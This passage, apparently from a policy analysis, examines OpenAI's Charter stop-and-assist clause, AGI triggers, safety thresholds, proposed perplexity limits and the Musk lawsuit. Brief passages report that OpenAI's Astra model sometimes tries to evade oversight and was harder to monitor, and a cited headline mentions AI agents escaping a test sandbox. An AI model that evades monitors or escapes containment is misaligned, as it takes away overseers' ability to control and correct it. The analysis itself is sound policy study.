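The California Attorney General did not fill this gap. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists the changes for which the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval, and paragraph 19 lists the events that require 21 days' notice. Neither list includes changes to the Charter. Paragraph 19 does refer to changes in the "PBC Delaware charter", but this means the certificate of incorporation, which Delaware lawyers commonly call a charter, not OpenAI's statement of principles.

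Delaware's press release refers more generally to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Jennings could argue that deleting the stop-and-assist clause was such a change, but this would be difficult because Not For Private Gain says Delaware's notice condition covers the same events as California's, apart from a move of headquarters.

Paragraph 4 may still restrict edits to the Charter, depending on the meaning of "as published" on OpenAI's website. If the phrase means whatever is on the page at any given time, OpenAI could delete the clause and comply by publishing the rest. The memorandum offers some support for this reading, since paragraph 3 ties the nonprofit's mission to its wording at the time of the recapitalization, while paragraph 4 contains no such date.

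Paragraph 4 could instead refer to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, which included the clause, and this is probably the better interpretation. If OpenAI could change the text whenever it liked, paragraph 4 would require almost nothing, and courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make a term pointless. The attorney general also agreed not to object on the basis of the information he had at the time. If the text is fixed, OpenAI would be wise to get California's consent before removing the clause, because the memorandum remains in force until both parties agree in writing to end it.

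Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms, so if OpenAI privately assured Bonta's staff during the negotiations that it would always keep the clause, they could not enforce that assurance as a separate term.

The consequences of abandoning the promise therefore depend both on the interpretation of paragraph 4 and on how OpenAI goes about it.

| What OpenAI might do | If it must only publish the Charter | If it must also follow the Charter | If the Charter is evidence of the mission |
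|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the clause | Breach if paragraph 4 fixes the 2025 text | Breach if paragraph 4 fixes the 2025 text | No automatic breach; the old text still helps explain the mission |
| Keep the clause online but announce that other principles replace it | No breach | Probable breach | The announcement invites questions about whether the mission has changed |
| Keep the clause online and refuse to help a rival that clearly qualifies | No breach | Breach | Strong evidence that directors neglected the mission |
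| Keep the clause online and decide that no rival qualifies | No breach | Breach only if the decision was dishonest or unreasonable | Weak evidence, unless the decision was plainly wrong |

OpenAI has little reason to delete the clause, since doing so would attract attention and might violate the memorandum. It can keep the text online and, whenever someone asks whether the clause applies, conclude that the rival is not value-aligned or not close enough to building AGI.

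### Would joining a rival count as a safety decision?

The stop-and-assist clause is much stronger if a decision to help a rival counts as a safety or security issue, because the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on such issues.

There is a good argument that the promise still binds OpenAI. OpenAI put it under the heading of long-term safety and said it wanted to leave enough time for safety precautions. Under paragraph 8, the mission-only rule also covers everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does in that role. If the committee concluded that OpenAI was cutting tests short to beat a careful rival, it would be hard to argue that the race was purely a business matter.

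The argument against is that giving up OpenAI's main business and lending its staff to a competitor would change the whole company and go well beyond the committee's work. The California Attorney General described that work as overseeing safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment". The PBC's directors could say that the company's future, unlike a model's risks, was not a safety issue. They would then have to weigh the interests of shareholders, who could lose much of their investment.

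It may be best to divide the decision into parts. Whether a race is making OpenAI's models unsafe is a safety question, so the directors should answer it without considering shareholders' losses. How to structure a merger and what price to charge for computing power look more like ordinary business questions. But the mission-only rule could lose much of its benefit if the directors classified the difficult part of the decision as business.

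The committee could carry out only part of the clause by itself. It can halt model releases, which would stop OpenAI from competing with new products, but it has no express power to make the PBC share research or staff with another company. The PBC's directors would have to agree to that, or the nonprofit would have to replace them with directors who did.

If the help took the form of a merger or a sale of the company, the nonprofit would also have to approve it. When deciding, the nonprofit's directors must act in support of the mission, whatever they think as directors of the PBC. Yet nearly all the nonprofit's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so helping a rival could greatly reduce what it can spend on charity. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, so Bonta would know in advance if OpenAI kept the promise by merging with a rival. Paragraph 19 does not require OpenAI to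 give him advance notice if it deletes the promise.

The mission-only rule wouldn't guarantee that OpenAI helped a rival. Directors who ignored shareholders could still believe that OpenAI was more likely than the rival to build AGI safely and share the benefits. Many people who run AI laboratories presumably believe this about their own. The rule forbids directors to refuse because the company would lose money, but a director with that motive could give a different reason, and outsiders would find it hard to prove it false.

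### How binding is the promise?

The advocates who followed the restructuring most closely think the clause survived. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Tyler Whitmer calls it "binding", and Not For Private Gain, whose statement Whitmer signed, wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to it by adopting the Charter. They argue that OpenAI adopted the Charter at the attorneys general's request, and that the attorneys general can take legal action if the company doesn't comply. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain again said the agreements require the PBC to adopt the Charter as its principles for pursuing the mission.

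The same advocates are more cautious about the details. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the clause would have to be in the certificate of incorporation "to legally bind the PBC". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he would have liked some of the Charter to be in the certificate. He still considered the Charter's inclusion in the attorneys general's conditions a good sign, because it would guide the officials who oversee the company even if it didn't guide the company itself.

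Whitmer's point about oversight is stronger than the claim that the clause is binding. The clause can matter even if no attorney general wins a lawsuit over it, because California's officials can ask about it at their regular meetings with OpenAI. Directors may take a promise more seriously if they expect to explain how they have applied it. This influence is useful, but it depends on the officials continuing to care about the subject.

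The main argument against the clause being binding is that an attorney general would have to prove so much to enforce it. The attorney general would first have to show that paragraph 4 requires the PBC to follow the Charter, not just publish it, and then provide evidence that the rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious, close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI could dispute all of this with its own forecasts and safety assessments, based largely on confidential evidence. The PBC's directors could also say that they had considered the clause carefully and reached a different conclusion.

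Even a court that accepted the attorney general's case would have trouble choosing a remedy. It could hardly write the "case-by-case" agreement, decide how many researchers OpenAI should lend, or force the rival to accept them. It might order OpenAI to negotiate or to reconsider its decision based only on the mission. The attorney general might do better to argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duty to the mission, and cite the clause as evidence. This would avoid the dispute over the grammar of paragraph 4, but the directors could still defend their judgement.

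If "binding" means that someone else could force OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival, the stronger case is that the promise does not bind, because no published text gives anyone a clear right to do that. The clause still matters, though some of the coverage of Altman's post treated it as if it didn't. OpenAI accepted a condition about the Charter to complete a restructuring worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would have to explain any decision to ignore one of the Charter's most specific promises.

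OpenAI could remove some of the doubt. In September 2026, when the company had not yet published its first annual report on the mission, Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm in that report that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe what it has done to prepare. A clear statement there would make it harder for the PBC's directors to claim later that they had agreed only to keep the Charter on a website.

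## Can an AGI trigger work if AGI arrives gradually?

A promise triggered by AGI can still work if AGI arrives gradually, but it needs a measurable threshold or someone outside OpenAI to decide when it applies. The Charter and the 2019 Microsoft contract had neither. OpenAI's leaders now describe AGI as a stretch of progress without a clear starting date, which makes it easy to say that a duty isn't due yet and, later, that the time for it has passed. The stop-and-assist clause is less affected than the other promises because it depends on a forecast. OpenAI now ties its safety commitments to particular dangerous abilities, and in November 2026 it proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities without specifying the first limit.

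### From an AGI moment to a series of systems

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to AGI, and that it would "significantly change" its plans for releasing models if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. The company still treated AGI as a future endpoint, but it expected to change its behavior as it approached.

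In December 2024, Altman again played down the importance of AGI. He told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as Alex Heath reported for The Verge. He said many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about would not come "at the AGI moment", because a long period of progress would separate AGI from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A month later, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said of OpenAI's five levels of AI progress that some people would call each one AGI, and that he hoped the levels would be more informative than asking "is it AGI, or is it not AGI?"

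In 2025, OpenAI made gradual arrival its official view. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

OpenAI concluded from this that releasing products "aids rather than opposes safety". It reasoned that if AGI came suddenly, developers could only rehearse for it by treating today's weaker systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, whereas if AGI comes gradually, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. The argument is reasonable, and it is also convenient for a company that sells access to its models. OpenAI later softened the passage, changing its description of the old approach from "disproportionate"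 caution, the wording Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, to "outsized" caution.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI had left unclear how fast it expected progress to be. A continuous process can take twenty years or twenty months. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world "within a few years", so it evidently didn't mean that progress would be slow. A gradual but fast arrival leaves little time to argue about whether one of OpenAI's promises applies.

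Altman has since become more dismissive of the term. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that in a livestream that autumn he called it "hugely overloaded" and said AGI would be a "process over a number of years". By late summer 2026 he was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

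He still saw AGI as a goal, though. In the same period he said that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might bring the company closer to AGI because it could produce new knowledge, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, which summarised a TIME profile.

Days after the "marketing term" remark, OpenAI released Astra, and Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Tech Trenches reported that he also told reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

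Altman and Brockman don't necessarily disagree. If AGI is a stretch of progress, a company can be partway through it without knowing when it entered. The newsletter Tech Trenches offers the less charitable explanation that OpenAI's account of AGI follows its financial interests. It points out that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after OpenAI and Microsoft had stopped tying payments to technical progress. By then, his remark had no financial consequences for OpenAI. But Altman was already playing AGI down in December 2024, when the threat of declaring it was one of OpenAI's best bargaining tools against Microsoft, so financial interests can't explain the whole change.

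### Why "no clear moment" doesn't mean "never"

The argument against AGI triggers is that if AGI arrives through a series of slightly better systems, no single system is clearly the first AGI. Informed people can then honestly disagree about whether AGI exists. Whoever owes a duty that starts at AGI can side with those who say "not yet", and because nobody can prove them wrong, the duty never takes effect.

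Most of this is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A gradual change can have an obvious result even without an obvious starting date. If AI did 95% of the world's paid work better than people, a company that denied having AGI under the Charter's definition would look ridiculous. Gradual arrival produces a period of dispute whose length is simple to estimate.

Suppose AI overtakes people at another 10% of paid work each year, and two sensible ways of counting that work, by wages and by hours, differ by 20 percentage points. One count will then pass 50%, the Charter's "most", two years before the other. In general, if the counts differ by D percentage points and AI gains r points a year, the dispute lasts D/r years. If a sudden breakthrough took AI from 10% to 90% in a month, the same 20-point difference would lead to a dispute of about a week.

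OpenAI's own example of a trigger for the stop-and-assist clause covers only the next two years. If lawyers took that long to settle whether AGI had arrived, the race to build it would be over by the time they finished.

The parties to a promise can avoid the dispute by agreeing on a numerical threshold in advance. Children grow up gradually, but the law still makes them adults on a particular birthday. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, could supply such a threshold. It measures how well models perform economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, which is close to what the Charter's definition of AGI covers. Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, although it published many other scores. The newsletter accepts that a high GDPval score wouldn't prove a model was AGI, because the test consists of one-off tasks and a job lasts for months.

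A numerical trigger can also go off too early. In January 2025, according to PYMNTS, Altman called the ARC-AGI challenge, a set of reasoning puzzles, "a North Star toward AGI" and said OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%, above the 85% pass mark. OpenAI did not treat this as the arrival of AGI, and there was little reason to. A contract trigger set at that score would have gone off at least a year and a half before even Brockman was ready to talk of an AGI era. People drafting a trigger therefore have to accept either a vague definition or a poor fit with AGI.

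### Events, forecasts and referees

Promises that take effect when AGI exists, such as the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's original licence, are the hardest to apply if AGI arrives gradually. Applying the exclusion required someone to judge that a particular system was AGI and the previous one was not. With gradual progress, the two systems might differ by only a few points on a few tests, while billions of dollars depended on the judgment.

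A promise that depends on a forecast avoids some of this trouble. Under the Charter's example, OpenAI must act when a rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People only have to agree that AGI is probably coming soon, rather than recognise it on the day it arrives. Steady progress makes that easier because forecasters can extend a trend. A sudden breakthrough would make this kind of promise less reliable, since the estimated odds might not pass one-half before AGI arrived.

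Forecasters still have to agree on what counts as AGI. Two forecasters may expect the same technical progress, but one may use a stricter definition that AI will meet two years later. That forecaster will say the odds of AGI within two years have passed one-half at about the time the other thinks AGI has already arrived. A two-year difference in definitions therefore eliminates the warning that a two-year forecast was supposed to give.

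The Charter's promise takes effect when a rival is expected to reach AGI soon, but only if the rival gets close "before we do". It would therefore lapse once OpenAI had AGI itself. If OpenAI officially adopted Brockman's view, it could go from saying that it was too early for the promise to apply to saying that it was too late, without acknowledging that the promise had ever applied. Brockman spoke only for himself, and OpenAI has not made this argument, but the Charter's wording allows it.

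The remaining option is to appoint an outside panel, which can settle a vague question because it has the authority to answer it. When progress is gradual, more answers are defensible, so it matters more who sits on the panel. It also matters who can bring the question to the panel. OpenAI could keep the expert panel in its October 2025 Microsoft contract idle by not declaring AGI. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the April 2026 deal left no panel to identify AGI and no formal obligation for OpenAI to announce it.

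The Charter would be much easier to apply if outside experts estimated each year how likely each laboratory was to build AGI within two years, using a fixed definition and confidential evidence from the laboratories. OpenAI would no longer make that estimate itself, though it could still refuse to act on it.

### Applying the Charter's test to current forecasts

Counted from December 2026, the Charter's two-year period ends in December 2028. OpenAI's leaders have made several forecasts relevant to this period. Besides Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch and the company's research goals, they include Altman's interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, reported by Fortune (2025), and comments in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. Brockman discussed the future of text models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and The Free Press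 Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* includes a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Does it meet the Charter's test? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026: OpenAI has already reached AGI | His personal judgement | If he is right, no rival can get there first | Axios |
| Brockman, 2026: text models are "going to go to AGI" | Not defined | No date, so nobody can tell | Big Technology |
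| Pachocki, November 2026: an avalanche of basic advances in training could begin "as soon as 2027" | Faster AI research, which is not the same as AGI | Within two years, but no odds | The Free Press Journal |
| OpenAI's goal: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A system that can do one occupation's work | Within two years, but a goal is not a probability | TechRadar |
| Altman: by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do | Total capacity, however anyone measures it | Within two years, but he said only that it "could" happen | Tech Newsday |
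| Altman, September 2025: he would be very surprised if AI could not do things by 2030 that people cannot | Exceeding people at some things | Probable, but perhaps not within two years | Fortune |

None of these forecasts uses the Charter's definition. Altman's prediction for 2028 comes closest, since AI with most of the world's intellectual capacity would probably outperform people at much of their work. An automated researcher could fall well short of that, or it could speed up progress so much that the other abilities followed within months.

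None of them gives the odds for a rival either, and the Charter's pledge depends on those odds. But if OpenAI really expects to automate its own research by March 2028, a competitor with similar models, researchers and computing power must have a similar chance. OpenAI could consistently deny this only by claiming a large lead. Altman hinted at one the day before Astra's release, when he told reporters that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He gave no date for them and did not compare them with other companies' models.

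For the stop-and-assist clause, the forecasts in the table matter more than an outsider's would, because OpenAI decides whether the promise applies. If it tells investors that it will automate research in 2028, it can hardly tell a regulator that AGI is too distant to think about. Outsiders may still sensibly discount the forecasts, because they come from people with a product to sell.

### Has Anthropic already met the conditions?

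If any company fits the Charter's description of a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", it is probably Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left in 2020 over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees.

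The argument that OpenAI should already yield to Anthropic was strongest in August 2026. Anthropic, a careful rival, had overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue and private valuation. Altman also conceded in the TIME interview that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be" on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model (iPhone in Canada, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*, 2026).

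That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was about to build AGI. Altman was comparing OpenAI with its own plans. Anthropic's revenue came largely from Claude Code, a programming tool. A company can sell a lot of software without being close to AGI under the Charter's definition.

OpenAI responded within weeks by saying that Astra had overtaken Anthropic's models. If the promise covers only rivals that are ahead, OpenAI could say that Anthropic no longer qualified. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI's own launch materials described a model that still sometimes tries to evade oversight. Astra's lead is therefore a poor reason to ignore a promise about safety.

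Quick changes in the lead are also to be expected if progress is gradual. If the leading laboratories release a new model every few months, the lead can change several times a year, and a promise that depends on who is ahead today will start or stop applying with each release. The Charter's two-year forecast should be steadier, since people can rarely learn much about 2028 from one model launch.

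OpenAI would also find it awkward to deny that Anthropic cares about safety. In September, Amodei published a plan to "pace the frontier", which called for common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Pachocki linked to Amodei's post in support when he proposed shared limits in November. The two companies may still differ about who should benefit from AGI, and OpenAI can always cite its charitable mission, which Anthropic doesn't share.

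A close race among several companies also makes the Charter's promise to assist a rival hard to apply. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of building AGI first. On a strict reading, the promise never applies, because neither rival has a better-than-even chance of being first. Now suppose that "success" only means building AGI within two years, whoever is first, and that the companies' chances are 70%, 65% and 60%. Both rivals then meet the condition, and the Charter has no rule for choosing which one to assist. OpenAI seems to have had a single front-runner in mind in 2018, but gradual progress among several well-funded companies makes that less likely.

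Even if OpenAI decided that Anthropic qualified, the two would have trouble agreeing on what to do. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that a plan for the companies to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then fell through. Lending a competitor researchers and computers would be a much bigger commitment than testing its product.

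They would also risk a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegations may fail, but a signed agreement for OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

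On the public evidence, Anthropic plausibly meets the Charter's conditions if a rival only has to be close to AGI, but nobody has shown that it meets them if the rival also has to be ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI could make its position much clearer by publishing its estimate of when its competitors will build AGI.

### From AGI to particular dangers

OpenAI now ties specific safety duties to abilities it can test. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity when it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

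When OpenAI found that Astra might reach the critical level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, and it later restricted the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios. Brockman announced the AGI era in the same week, but his announcement did not change OpenAI's obligations.

A threshold of this kind works well when progress is gradual. Before each release, OpenAI can test whether the new model can break into a well-defended computer, and it doesn't need to decide whether the model is generally intelligent. It can also take precautions when it only suspects that a model has crossed the threshold, as it did with Astra.

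But OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can change the rules. In its 2025 safety statement, OpenAI described revision as a "built-in principle" of the framework, meant to keep it from locking in safety methods that become obsolete. It is sensible to revise a technical standard this way, but worrying that OpenAI can also revise its promises. The cybersecurity threshold also covers much less than the old AGI promises did. It can delay a dangerous product, but it doesn't address who profits from AGI or what OpenAI should do about a competitor.

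OpenAI has considered other markers for when AI developers might slow down. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it raised the question of whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. OpenAI presented this as a decision for the world and did not commit to slowing down.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

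OpenAI returned to the question a year later, when it proposed limits that every leading developer would accept. On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested a way to measure these limits. Altman and Brockman set out the general idea eight days later.

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, describes how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%.

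OpenAI published its own results, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal summarised them. The probabilities below follow from OpenAI's figures if it used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
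| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model starts to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | More transformative abilities, which OpenAI can't identify in advance |

The mathematics result complicates OpenAI's claim that progress is continuous. The company had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After it switched to the model at about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. A small improvement in prediction came with a sudden change in what the model could do. If other abilities appear in the same way, developers may not see a dangerous one coming, and a limit on perplexity could stop them before they reach it.

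Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level until they have reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The need for a successor was already more urgent because of Astra, which OpenAI admitted was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

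On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, under their proposal, the limits should change as safety measures and human abilities improve, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a system that did what they intended, if they could no longer understand it.

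Perplexity is a weak measure on its own, and OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests. The blogger Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Between those releases, OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length, mostly in later stages of training that perplexity doesn't capture. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress.

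Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI made this objection and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A common test set would help, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data.

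These problems are probably easier to solve than the missing terms. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Reuters found that he also had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI now has something it can measure, unlike the condition in its Charter, but it has not said what number would oblige it to stop.

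OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop even if other developers don't. In September, Pachocki wrote in an essay on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that month it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman, in their November post, cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to promise the same.

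The stop-and-assist clause would require OpenAI to stop competing so that another company could build AGI safely. Under the November proposal, every company would wait at the same point and then continue. The proposal suits gradual progress better, because there would be no clear moment when one company reaches AGI, and OpenAI would give up much less. But it depends on competitors who have not agreed to it, whereas OpenAI made the Charter's promise without requiring anyone else to do the same.

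## What did the Musk lawsuit decide about OpenAI's founding promises?

The lawsuit decided very little about OpenAI's founding promises. In May 2026 a federal jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict without ruling on whether the company had broken its promises. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source, and his case rested on those two conditions. By the time of the trial he was not asking the court to enforce the stop-and-assist clause or any other promise triggered by AGI. Earlier in the case, the judge held that a donor can sue in California to enforce the purpose of a charitable gift, which is the ruling most useful to future critics.

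### Who sued whom

Musk filed the case (No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR) on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In November he expanded it to 26 claims and added as plaintiffs his AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, an employee of his who had served on OpenAI's board. The court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the defendants as Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and twenty of its affiliates, Microsoft, and two people with ties to both companies. It also lists California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, but only because he had not responded when the plaintiffs asked him to join their side.

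Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity while they planned a business. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. Some press reports put the total at $45 million. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "relentless" campaign against the company that included harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets.

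Most of the 26 claims never came near a jury. The ones that lasted longest all concerned the founding promises in some way.

| Claim | Promise or duty behind it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Musk gave money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and open source | The jury found it too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI had an implied agreement with Musk about his gifts | The jury found it too late |
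| Fraud | Altman and Brockman assured Musk in 2017 and 2018 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Constructive fraud | The charitable trust gave OpenAI a special duty to Musk | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Microsoft helped OpenAI breach the trust | The jury did not need to decide it |

Musk had also claimed that OpenAI broke an implied contract. In October 2025 the judge made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment. So the trial could not have ended with a finding that OpenAI's founders had breached a contract with him.

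### A "toss-up" in March 2025

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm no court could repair later. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025, ruling that Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits" (Fortune, 2025).

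On the charitable trust claim, the judge found a series of emails but no contract or gift document setting out terms, according to Courthouse News. She rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments to Musk, but she called the question a "toss-up" and found that the emails did not meet the high standard for an injunction.

She was much more sympathetic to Musk on what would follow if he proved that a trust existed. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) quotes her as agreeing that a nonprofit causes "significant and irreparable harm" when it uses the public's money to convert into a for-profit. Fortune (2025) concludes that she would be inclined to block the conversion if Musk's gifts had created a trust.

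The judge found that Musk's standing as a donor, meaning his right to bring the claim at all, was sufficient for that motion. Musk had failed to show that a trust probably existed, which is a question of evidence that a trial could settle. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, instead thought the obstacle was standing.

Gonzalez Rogers offered an autumn 2025 trial on the core claims because the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accepted, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial was delayed to spring 2026, and by then the attorneys general had let the recapitalization go ahead.

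### Can a donor enforce a charity's promises?

OpenAI asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had never created a charitable trust and, as a donor, had no right to enforce one. The judge refused in January 2026. Her order, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, is the most detailed ruling in the case on the founding promises.

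California once let only its attorney general enforce charitable trusts. In 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust, such as trustees. In 2005, a state appeals court applied this to a donor who had paid for a professorship at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would go elsewhere if the school did not meet the terms. The court let the donor sue after the school failed to hire a qualified person.

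Gonzalez Rogers followed these cases and a standard legal reference work, the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which says the person who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. Musk could therefore sue as a donor, whether or not Bonta chose to act.

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he gave much of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts at an investment firm from which the donor recommends grants. The firm legally owns the money, so OpenAI said Musk had given up any interest in it. The judge disagreed, partly because such a rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

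That left the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a charity creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had made an ordinary gift to support its mission, while Musk said he had attached his two conditions. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

The judge also ruled that a donor's condition need not go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital already does research. By the same reasoning, a donor could require a nonprofit to remain one. This matters beyond Musk's case because a donor to OpenAI would often want only that it keep to its stated mission. But she decided only that Musk's claim could go to trial, not that a trust existed, and other courts do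 not have to follow her ruling on who may sue.

### What the founders wrote in private

The case made public some frank writing by Greg Brockman. In September 2017, Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

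In his private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if OpenAI converted three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting without him. Gonzalez Rogers said the notes could support a finding that Brockman had intended to deceive Musk.

The notes are strong evidence that at least one founder understood the nonprofit structure as a promise and doubted that OpenAI would keep it, but weaker evidence of what Musk wanted. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow", though he insisted during the same talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

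Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial to "streamline" the case, leaving two of the original 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). As a result, no jury ruled on whether Brockman had lied.

### What the case revealed about the return cap

In pretrial testimony, a witness speaking on OpenAI's behalf said investors' returns were capped at "north of $250 billion" in total. The judge also described the limits on Microsoft's returns in a factual record that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

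| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
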